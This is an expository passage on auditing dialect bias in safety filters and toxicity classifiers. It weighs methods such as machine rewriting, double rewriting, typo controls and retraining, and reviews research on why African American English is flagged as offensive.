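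NSFW-T treated harmless prompts in Indian English almost exactly like the originals, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in the original wording. It is therefore too broad to say that the filters penalise non-standard English. Only some of these rewrites contain whatever raises NSFW-T's scores.

### What a round trip can miss

GPT-5.4 might have changed what the prompts describe. To check, Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect versions back into standard English, and compared the translations with the originals. OpenAI's moderation service gave both texts the same verdict in 98.9% of the pairs. A third language model rated how harmful the resulting image would be on a five-point scale, and gave both texts the same rating in 94.9% of the pairs. A model that specialises in comparing texts judged 98.5% of the pairs to have the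 same content.

Kim and colleagues also generated images from the original and rewritten prompts with no safety filter. For harmless prompts, the two images were much more alike than images from different prompts on the same subject. Harmful prompts rewritten in Jamaican English produced images that were less similar to those from the originals. Kim and colleagues suspect that the image generator handled unfamiliar words poorly, but they can't rule out that the rewriting changed the prompts' meaning.

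These checks are good evidence that the rewrites depict the same scenes, but much weaker evidence that only the dialect changed. One AAE rewrite described a boy as "tired as hell" instead of "exhausted". A translator producing standard English may well turn that phrase back into "exhausted", so the back-translation would match the original even though GPT-5.4 had added a mild swear word. A Chicano English rewrite added "and stuff" to the description of a train with "headlights and interior lights glowing", and its NSFW-T score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. The harmless originals are strings of photographic keywords, while many of the rewrites are chatty. NSFW-T may be reacting to casual language in general, which speakers of standard English use too.

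Rewriting the same prompts in casual standard English, with "and stuff" but without dialect grammar or spelling, could separate the two explanations. If NSFW-T also flagged 40% of these prompts, casual style would explain most of the result for Chicano English. Native speakers could also write the dialect versions, or at least check them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that native speakers did neither.

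### Rewriting twice

When asked to change one attribute of a text, language models also make unrequested changes, such as correcting typos and tidying formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy. The paper studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, but the method suits any system that turns text into a number.

Let *x* be a message in the standard language, D(*x*) a machine rewrite of it in the dialect, and S(D(*x*)) a second rewrite that puts the result back into the standard language. If R is the filter's score, there are two ways to estimate the effect of the dialect:

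single rewrite: R(D(*x*)) − R(*x*)

double rewrite: R(D(*x*)) − R(S(D(*x*))).

The single estimate compares the original text with a machine-rewritten dialect version, so the difference includes every side effect of the rewriting. The double estimate compares the dialect version with a control, which is the original rewritten into the dialect and back, so a machine has edited both texts. Suppose the original scores 0.20, the dialect version 0.60 and the control 0.35. The single estimate is then 0.40 and the double estimate is 0.25. The remaining 0.15 comes from changes that were still there after the text was rewritten back, so they have nothing to do with the dialect.

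Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer, since starting a film review with a vowel shouldn't affect the score a reward model gives it. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it didn't start with a vowel, and rewrite it again so that it did. One misspelled review scored −7.6, but both rewrites scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. For this review, the single estimate is that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, and the double estimate is zero. Across the whole dataset, the single estimate became less accurate as the typos increased, while the double estimate stayed close to zero.

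The correction also mattered for real reward models. These models seem to give long answers higher scores, but most of that apparent effect disappeared under double rewriting. The method is fairly cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

The proof that double rewriting works needs two assumptions. The side effects must be equally likely in both directions, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. A dialect can easily break the first assumption. If the model adds "as hell" when rewriting into the dialect and removes it when rewriting back, the phrase appears in only one of the two texts, and the double estimate still counts it as an effect of the dialect. The second assumption is doubtful for scores that can't go above 1, because a side effect can raise a score of 0.95 by at most 0.05.

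Kim and colleagues already have the texts they need for the double estimate. They scored the back-translations with OpenAI's service but not with NSFW-T, the filter with the largest increase in false positives. If NSFW-T flagged about 16% of the back-translated harmless prompts, as it did with the originals, side effects that remain after back-translation could not explain the increase.

### Typos as a control for unfamiliar text

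A filter may also give erratic scores to any text unlike its training data. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation with typos. They used CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the distance between the embeddings of each dialect rewrite and its original, then added random typos to the original until its embedding had moved equally far. They repeated this with five sets of typos. If filters react only to unfamiliarity, the typos should change the scores as much as the dialect does.

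| Filter and measure | Dialect | Change from dialect | Change from typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | Chicano English | +28.17 points | −0.12 | +28.29 |
| NSFW-T, harmful prompts flagged | AAE | +16.47 | −3.77 | +20.24 |
| LatentGuard, harmless prompts flagged | AAE | +4.29 | +3.09 | +1.20 |
| OpenAI, harmful prompts flagged | Jamaican English | −4.60 | −2.79 | −1.81 |

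Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to dialect features rather than general noise. Their figures support this much better for NSFW-T than for the other two filters. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false positives almost as much as AAE did, and for Chicano, Indian and Jamaican English, typos raised them more than the dialect did. OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts when they were in Jamaican English, but typos account for more than half of that increase.

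A deeper weakness of the control is that equal distance in CLIP doesn't mean equal unfamiliarity to a filter. The procedure makes the typo version and the dialect version equally far from the original in CLIP's embedding, but their distances can still differ in the filter's own internal representation. CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions, while NSFW-T is built on DistilBERT, a language model trained on text alone. In NSFW-T's representation, "grotgsque" may be much further from "grotesque" than "gettin'" is from "getting", or much closer. OpenAI doesn't disclose the inner workings of its service, so outsiders can't measure these distances for its filter.

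Kim and colleagues found that, within CLIP, the dialect moved a text in a slightly different direction than typos did. They take this as further evidence that the filters react to dialect features. It also suggests that typos are an imperfect substitute for the unfamiliarity of a dialect.

Typos also have side effects because they garble the words that make a prompt harmful. A prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" scored 0.77 on NSFW-T, but 0.13 when the phrase was misspelled as "grotgsque, flesy monster". Of the 20.24 points in the table's second row, 3.77 come from typos hiding harmful content and 16.47 from the AAE rewrites.

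For all five dialects, typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so the mismatch between CLIP and DistilBERT would have to be enormous for unfamiliarity alone to explain a rise of 28 points. Indian English also provides some evidence against that explanation. By CLIP's measure, the harmless Indian English rewrites moved about as far from the originals as the Singaporean ones (similarities of 0.75 and 0.74), yet NSFW-T's false positives rose by only 0.1 points for Indian English and 5.7 for Singaporean English. The harmful prompts are weaker evidence because their Indian English versions were nearly identical to the originals, with a similarity of 0.97.

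A stronger control would use the filter's own model to measure how unfamiliar the text is, which anyone can do for NSFW-T because it is open source. For a secret filter, the team could try several different controls, such as typos, casual standard English and old-fashioned prose, and check whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

### Retraining as a test of the cause

Pairs show what a filter reacts to now, but not how it came to react that way. To study this, Kim and colleagues trained DistilBERT on their own prompts, varying the share written in standard English. They compared ordinary training with two other methods. One draws equal numbers of examples from every combination of dialect and label in each training step. The other, GroupDRO, does the same but also focuses on whichever combination the model currently handles worst.

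| Share of standard English | Training method | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 5.24 |
| 99.5% | Balanced draws | 3.00 |
| 99.5% | Balanced draws and worst-group focus (GroupDRO) | 2.93 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 0.12 |
| Equal shares of six varieties | Ordinary | 0.00 |

They credit balanced exposure for the improvement, because the extra focus on the worst group added almost nothing. But the fall from 5.24 to 3.00 at 99.5% could easily be chance, since the standard deviation over ten runs was 6.80 points for ordinary training and 5.56 for balanced draws. The evidence for exposure itself is stronger, because about 40 prompts in dialect, 1% of a training set of roughly 4,150, were enough to remove nearly all of the gap.

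A shortcut may explain the surprising finding that 40 examples are enough to teach a model five dialects. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the harmless prompts as comma-separated keywords, but the harmful prompts came from another dataset, and many are full sentences. A model trained only on standard English could learn that keywords are harmless and sentences are harmful. Rewriting a harmless prompt in chatty dialect would then make it look harmful, and training on a few harmless examples in dialect would undo the rule. This would also explain why the entire gap was in false positives. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it applies only to the retrained models, since the original NSFW-T was not trained on these prompts.

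### Rewriting by rule

A computer program can also apply the grammar of a dialect rule by rule, so that researchers know exactly what changed. Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) did this in *DIA-HARM* for 50 varieties of English with Multi-VALUE, a tool with 189 rules drawn from an atlas of English dialects. One rule turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces", and another "we need" into "we are needing". They rewrote news and social media posts from nine collections of true and false claims, and tested 16 disinformation detectors on about 195,000 of the rewritten texts.

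Detectors trained only on standard English did slightly worse on the rewritten human texts. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of false claims caught, mostly fell by 1.4% to 3.6%, though one rose by 11.4%.

The direction of the errors depended on the training data. After training on standard English alone, the detectors missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. After training on dialect text alone, they flagged more true claims in 43 dialects, and after training on a mixture, they did so in all 50, though a single detector was responsible for much of the increase after mixed training. An auditor using the same rewrites could therefore report that detectors miss too much disinformation in dialects or that they flag too many true claims, depending on the training data. These results also suggest that more dialect data does not always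 close the gap, although the retraining of DistilBERT might seem to show that it does.

Rewriting text with rules avoids the chattiness that a language model adds, but it can produce text that nobody would write, such as "Our democracys are". Lucas and colleagues screened the rewrites with automatic measures of quality and kept 94% of them. Those measures are based on standard English, and they rejected more than a quarter of the Chicano English texts but less than 1% of the Hong Kong English ones. Lucas and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because real dialect also differs in vocabulary and style. But the estimates may not be a lower bound, because a program can put more unusual grammar in a sentence than a speaker would, and the result might be harder for a detector to classify than real dialect.

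### When an experiment contradicts an audit

Matched pairs can overturn the conclusion of an ordinary audit. The clearest example comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. An audit tested three commercial systems on portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia, and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. The obvious explanation was that the systems handled dark skin badly.

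In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two gender classifiers, which showed the same pattern on a similar set of portraits. They then used an image generator to create 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. Within each set, the faces varied in skin tone, hair length and gender, while the generator held other features roughly constant. Paid annotators described every face, and their answers served as the correct labels. The researchers removed unrealistic and ambiguous images, as well as the faces of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

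On the matched faces, skin tone had almost no effect on the error rate, but hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all affected it. The classifiers often mistook women with short hair for men, whatever their skin colour. In the parliamentary portraits, almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so errors caused by short hair seemed to be caused by dark skin. The experiment suggested adding pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour to the training data, whereas the audit had suggested adding more pictures of dark-skinned women.

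The experiment did not fully isolate each attribute either. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often gave him a beard, which probably hid errors that long hair alone would have caused. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The annotators had recorded beards, so Balakrishnan and colleagues could adjust for them, but nobody had recorded earrings. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have reduced errors on dark-skinned women, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested only two research classifiers, so their finding does not apply directly to the commercial systems.

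*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the approach from guessing gender to recognising individuals. It describes 48,000 pairs of artificial faces and 555,000 human judgements. Some of these judgements were about whether two faces belong to the same person, because an artificial face has no true identity to check against.

### Can a social category be swapped at all?

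The face experiment treated hair length as a separate variable, but hairstyles can be part of how people recognise and treat Black women. If so, a classifier that fails on those hairstyles arguably does have a problem with race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a general objection of this kind to causal tests of discrimination in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The usual causal account treats sex and choice of department as separate variables, with an arrow from sex to department and arrows from both to admission. Researchers can then ask what would happen if an applicant's sex changed and the department stayed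 the same.

Changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed makes sense only if the causal model is modular, meaning that one arrow can change while the others stay as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories don't work this way. In their view, being a woman is a social position, and much of what researchers list as effects of sex, possibly including which subjects women tend to study, partly constitutes that position, just as having three sides is part of being a triangle and not an effect of it. On this view, removing all of these supposed effects would leave only a bodily feature, without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that counterfactual tests may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

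One reply is that an experiment can change the race or sex someone is perceived to have, without changing the trait itself. In a hiring audit, researchers send employers identical applications under different names, so only the employer's beliefs about the applicant vary. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend studying perceived traits instead of actual ones. This also makes the timing clear, since whatever happened before the employer read the name can't be a result of reading it. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, similarly propose treating race as a bundle of components, some of which a researcher can change.

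Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceptions can't always be separated from each other. For example, seeing someone as Black and seeing that person as threatening may be parts of one perception, so it makes little sense to ask how perceived race would affect a decision if perceived threat were held fixed. A name on an application raises a similar difficulty, because it may suggest social class as well as race.

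The reply about perception is stronger for a text filter than for an employer or a police officer. A filter that receives only text can't respond to anything else about the writer, and a team can change the text and observe the score directly. The team can therefore test whether "finna" raises a score without settling what a dialect or a race is. The objection matters more when the team moves from the score to a claim about unfair treatment. A filter that gives a reclaimed slur the same score whoever writes it passes every test that changes the writer's identity but keeps the words, even though the slur's meaning depends on who writes it. To call that result fair or unfair, the team has to decide what the word means within the group, which it can't learn from matched pairs.

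Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also affects how the team should report its results. If the team rewrites messages in the dialect but removes the slang to keep the pairs "clean", finding no effect shows only that the filter doesn't react to the remaining grammar and spelling. The filter could still react to the dialect when the slang is included.

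## Why is African American English flagged as offensive more often?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why toxicity classifiers flag African American English (AAE) so often. The first is that people who did not know the dialect labelled harmless tweets as offensive, and classifiers learned from those labels. The second is that AAE speakers may use more of the words that classifiers penalise. The third is that grammatical forms such as "he be working" may raise the toxicity score even when every word is mild.

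More than one of these explanations can be true. "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary AAE way to say "I saw him yesterday". If annotators label such sentences offensive, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to penalise the word "ass". Labels and vocabulary then both play a part, but how much each contributes is in dispute.

The best-known evidence dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns word-counting models, small neural networks and early language models, all now outdated. Studies of newer language models have confirmed some of the findings and shown that the rest are more complicated.

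### Labels from people who did not know the dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that many researchers used as training data. Paid online workers had sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 others into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Nobody had recorded the writers' dialect, so Sap and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be AAE. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

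The correlation with the most serious label was much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the smaller collection and 0.14 for "hateful" in the larger. Workers mostly placed AAE tweets in the milder category, which also covers swearing without hatred.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection. The first network labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in "white-aligned" English, meaning tweets whose words are typical of white neighbourhoods. "Non-offensive" appears to mean any tweet with a label other than "offensive", so some of these errors may be hate speech that the network labelled as merely offensive. The second network wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

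These error rates are limited evidence about the labels, because Sap and colleagues counted errors against the workers' own labels. A harmless tweet that a worker had wrongly marked offensive therefore counted as a correct flag. The first network also classified as harmless only 1.1% of the AAE tweets that workers had labelled hateful or offensive, compared with 7.9% of the white-aligned ones. An accurate score can produce the same pattern if one group sends more borderline messages.

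An experiment by Sap and colleagues provides stronger evidence. New workers rated whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with "no" counting as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and some were asked to consider the writer's likely race. The mean rating for African American English (AAE) tweets was 0.55 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.44 in each of the other two conditions. The share of "yes" answers for these tweets fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider race.

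The tweets were identical in all three conditions, so neither vocabulary nor grammar can explain the drop. The labels depended partly on what workers knew about the speaker. However, the experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. When workers were asked whether a tweet offended them personally, thinking about race lowered the mean rating from 0.33 to 0.25, but the effect of knowing the dialect could have been due to chance.

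### Do the annotators' own beliefs matter?

If prejudice distorts the labels, prejudiced annotators should rate AAE as more offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Some posts were in AAE without swearing, some contained swearing but no AAE, and some expressed anti-Black views.

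People with more racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). But nothing the researchers measured, including racist beliefs, was significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers had expected Black and white participants to differ in how offensive they found AAE, but found no detectable difference.

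In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and this time the AAE posts could include swear words and slurs. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was largest for posts containing the n-word spelled with an "-a", which many Black speakers use as a friendly term (the coefficient was 0.47, compared with 0.21 for AAE posts in general). The two studies used different people and posts, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, the comparison suggests that annotators disagree more about taboo words in AAE than about the dialect itself.

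Hiring Black annotators would probably not be enough to fix the labels. A person's race doesn't show how well they know African American English (AAE), and we can't assume that every annotator knows English well. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) notes that 48% of the workers who labelled the larger of the two tweet collections were in Venezuela. Using feminist and anti-racist activists as annotators didn't solve the problem either. A classifier trained on their labels called tweets in AAE sexist almost twice as often as tweets in standard English.

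### How much do particular words explain?

Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-counting classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote "black-aligned" English and 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote "white-aligned" English. To see whether vocabulary explained the differences between the two groups, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word ending in "-a", then only those that contained "bitch".

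The table shows the rate at which each classifier gave a label to black-aligned tweets, divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Smaller collection, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Larger collection, hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
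| Larger collection, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Activists' labels, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

Comparing only tweets that contained the same word usually narrowed the gap without closing it, and in a few cases the gap reversed. But among tweets with "bitch", the ratio for "hateful" rose from 1.81 to 2.73. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to persist beyond these keywords.

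For the first two collections, however, most of the remaining difference was in which bad label a tweet received. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets containing the n-word as hate speech and 41.8% as offensive, a total of 99.6%, compared with 99.2% for white-aligned tweets. Because nearly all tweets containing the word were flagged in both groups, the comparison can reveal little about whether grammar also raises the flag rate.

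But these two words are too rare to explain the overall gap. The same classifier flagged 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. The n-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets would account for only about 3.3 of the 13.8 points. The rest must come from tweets that contain neither word, which may include other swear words, slang, unfamiliar spelling or actual abuse.

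In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues tested vocabulary more broadly by editing the tweets. They trained two classifiers based on BERT, an early language model that processes words in context, using the same two collections as Sap and colleagues. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

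| Training data and label | Original tweets | Edited tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Smaller collection, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Larger collection, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Larger collection, hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Harris and colleagues say that removing swear words reduced toxic classifications by roughly 20 to 30%. The edited tweets were still flagged far more often than AAE tweets in general, 28.5% of which the first classifier called offensive. Incomplete editing may be part of the reason, since only 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. One edited tweet, which complained of "relationship or man problems", still had a swear word in its hashtag, and the classifier changed its label from offensive to hate speech.

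In 2023, Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, using their own list of replacements because they could not recreate the original. They also found that removing swear words led to fewer toxic labels, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the list. The 20 to 30% figure therefore depends partly on which substitutions were used.

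A larger problem is that the experiment used only AAE tweets. Swearing raises toxicity scores in standard English too, so the experiment shows that swear words matter but not how much of the gap between dialects they explain. In the running case, the team would need to edit the swear words out of both groups' messages. If that lowered the false positive rate from 8% to 4% for dialect speakers and from 3% to 2% for other users, swearing would account for three of the gap's five percentage points.

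### A measure of dialect made out of words

Sap, Davidson, Harris and their colleagues all used the same model to decide which tweets were in AAE. Its creators collected tweets with location data and matched them to census figures on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. The model learned which words were typical of each population, and it uses them to estimate how much of a tweet's language is typical of Black neighbourhoods.

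The n-word with "-a" is fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, so it probably helps the model recognise AAE. It also triggers toxicity classifiers. The reasoning is then partly circular, because a tweet is more likely to count as AAE if it contains a word that classifiers flag, and researchers then find that classifiers flag AAE. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the disparities they found.

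A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose dialect speakers write 1,000 harmless messages, 100 of which contain a swear word. A filter flags all 100 of these and 3% of the other 900, so its actual false positive rate is 12.7%. Now suppose a dialect detector recognises 80% of the messages with swear words as dialect, but only 20% of the rest, so it selects 80 messages with swear words and 180 without. The filter flags about 85 of these 260 messages, which gives a measured rate of 33%. The difference comes entirely from which messages the detector selected.

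The model does measure more than swearing. Its creators found that the tweets it rates as strongly black-aligned also have the spellings and grammar that linguists associate with AAE. Davidson and colleagues reduced the circularity by selecting users by their average score across all their tweets, so mild tweets counted too. But a user who swears a lot would still be more likely to qualify.

Sap and colleagues avoided this problem with a second dataset of 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race. When the researchers grouped tweets by estimated dialect, their first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. When they grouped tweets by users' reported race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to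 6.5.

Circularity did not necessarily produce the other 13.7 points. Many African Americans write some or all of their tweets in standard English, which would narrow a gap between races even if classifiers penalised every AAE tweet. The dialect estimate correlated only weakly with reported race (0.21), so comparing dialects is different from comparing races. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could remove the suspected words from the dialect model and estimate the dialect again from the remaining words. They could also ask AAE speakers to identify which tweets are in AAE.

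Both comparisons also assume, as Sap and colleagues put it, that "the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in a particular dialect". Nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse, so the percentages are flag rates, not error rates. If the assumption is wrong, some of the difference could be correct flags. It is a reasonable starting point, but the data can't confirm it, because annotators who misunderstand the dialect can't reliably judge how toxic it is. Davidson and colleagues even expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, since African Americans are often its targets. If they were right, even equal flag rates for racism would be a sign of error.

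### Is swearing part of the dialect?

Whether swearing is a confounder or a mediator depends on the word and how the writer uses it.

In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" means "him". Linguists call this feature of African American English (AAE) the "ass camouflage construction". Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave the original sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Harris and colleagues replaced "ass" with "butt", which removes an AAE construction as well as a swear word. "Ass" is therefore a mediator between dialect and toxicity score, so adjusting for it would hide part of the dialect's effect.

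The friendly use of the n-word is also part of the dialect, but Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user addresses a Black user with it. A classifier that never flags the word would miss some abuse, and one that always flags it would silence people who use it among friends. The problem extends beyond AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes in which a toxicity scorer rated a significant number of American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

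Other swearing may have little to do with dialect. If the AAE tweets in a sample come from younger users, and younger people swear more in any dialect, age is a confounder. The kind of conversation is another if one group mostly chats with friends and the other mostly shares news. A team can check for both by comparing users of the same age in the same kind of conversation. If AAE speakers still use a word more often, the word is more likely to be part of the dialect.

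The answer also depends on what "offensive" means. According to Harris and colleagues, the label in the smaller collection covers any text with profanity, whether or not it does harm. By that definition, "I saw his ass yesterday" is correctly labelled, and the mistake is to remove it because of the label. However, the annotators were told to judge the whole tweet, not particular words. A platform that wants to remove only harmful messages should measure errors against a label for harm. Otherwise, it will blame annotators for a problem caused by its own choice of category.

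### Does grammar matter without the swearing?

Harris and colleagues also looked at grammar. They listed phrases for four features of AAE: auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), markers such as the "be" in "he be working", words before the verb such as "ain't", and sentence patterns such as the double negative. They checked how often the classifiers flagged tweets with each feature.

The first classifier labeled 28.5% of all 50,000 AAE tweets offensive. For tweets with one of the first three features, the rate was between 27.9% and 28.7%, depending on the feature. The rate for sentence patterns was 25.4%, but only 138 tweets had them. Harris and colleagues conclude that these features have little effect.

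That conclusion holds only for differences within AAE. The dialect model had rated every tweet in the comparison as at least 90% likely to be AAE, so tweets without the listed phrases could contain other AAE grammar. If AAE grammar of any kind raised the score, it would affect all the groups, and their rates could still match. Harris and colleagues call for a direct comparison with equivalent sentences in standard English.

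*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models on 20 short messages, each written in both standard English and African American English (AAE). The AAE versions used nine features, almost all of them grammar or pronunciation, such as "ain't", "gon'" and verbs ending in "-in'". Eighteen of the 19 models judged the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average increase across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 rated the AAE versions as angrier, by an average of 15.3 points.

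This is the best evidence that grammar matters even when the vocabulary stays nearly the same. But 20 pairs are very few, and the 19 models may have learned from much the same text, so their results shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations. All the messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so the result may not apply to harmless small talk, and some "toxic" verdicts may have been right. Törnberg also didn't test versions in casual standard English, so the models may have reacted partly to informality. Informality could also have contributed to the much larger effect in a separate set of self-introductions, where the models called the AAE versions professional 77 points less often.

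Other work suggests that grammar affects how language models treat AAE, though this evidence does not come from toxicity scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models sentences in AAE and tested which of two continuations they preferred. The models tended to choose standard English, and features of sentence structure triggered this preference most strongly.

Spelling may matter too. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found that Perspective gave "Cant fuhgit you" a toxicity score of 0.24 and "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity scorer, gave them 0.76 and 0.03. Neither sentence contains a swear word, but a classifier might mistake "fuhgit" for a disguised one. In larger tests, they found that expressions from a dictionary of AAE often predicted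 higher toxicity scores, even after controlling for parts of speech and categories of words. The effect was stronger online than in spoken interviews. AAE expressions can include slurs, so vocabulary could explain this result at least as well as spelling or grammar.

### When language models write the labels

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of paid workers to label training data, but this doesn't necessarily remove bias against AAE. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven collections of posts, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate for tweets in AAE than for tweets in standard English.

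Okpala and Cheng also tried identifying the dialect in the prompt, a remedy that had worked with human annotators. AAE tweets then received negative labels more often. People who are told the dialect may reconsider what the words mean or take care not to appear prejudiced, whereas the dialect's name may cause a model to draw on associations from its training data. Either way, a team can't assume that an instruction that helps human reviewers will also help a model.

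Giving models a fuller explanation of reclaimed slurs has had little success. *Policy Over Purpose* tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. All eight did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

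Some of these errors may come from missing information. Members of the affected communities labelled the posts, and they were told to answer one question as if the author belonged to the group. A system given only the text has to infer whether the author belongs to the group, and better definitions can't supply that information.

Systems outside moderation also tend to misread AAE as angry. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested systems that detect emotions in tweets. On text with many AAE features, the best-performing systems falsely detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often. A filter that relied on such a system to judge whether a message was harmful would start from distorted input.

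### Is it the dialect or the speaker's identity?

A model that penalises African American English may be reacting to the words and grammar, or it may infer that the writer is Black and react to that. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) compared these two explanations by altering 3,000 sentences in two ways. In one version, they named the speaker's ethnicity, as in "The Indian person said", and kept the sentence's original wording. In the other, a language model rewrote the sentence in a dialect. They then counted how often four models changed their verdict on whether the sentence was hateful.

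| Model | African American speaker named | Rewritten in AAE | British speaker named | Rewritten in British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |

In three of the four models, rewriting text in African American English (AAE) changed more verdicts than naming an African American speaker did. But British rewrites changed at least as many verdicts as AAE rewrites in those models, which suggests that much of the effect comes from rewriting itself. One British rewrite changed the meaning as well as the dialect. It turned a wish to shoot children into talk of "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the verdict changed from hateful to not hateful. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, most changes were from hateful to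 not hateful, so they weren't new false positives.

More generally, tests on machine-made AAE are an imperfect guide to how classifiers treat real AAE. *FuzzE*, a tool that converts standard English into AAE to test classifiers, produced estimates of unfairness that agreed only moderately with those from real AAE.

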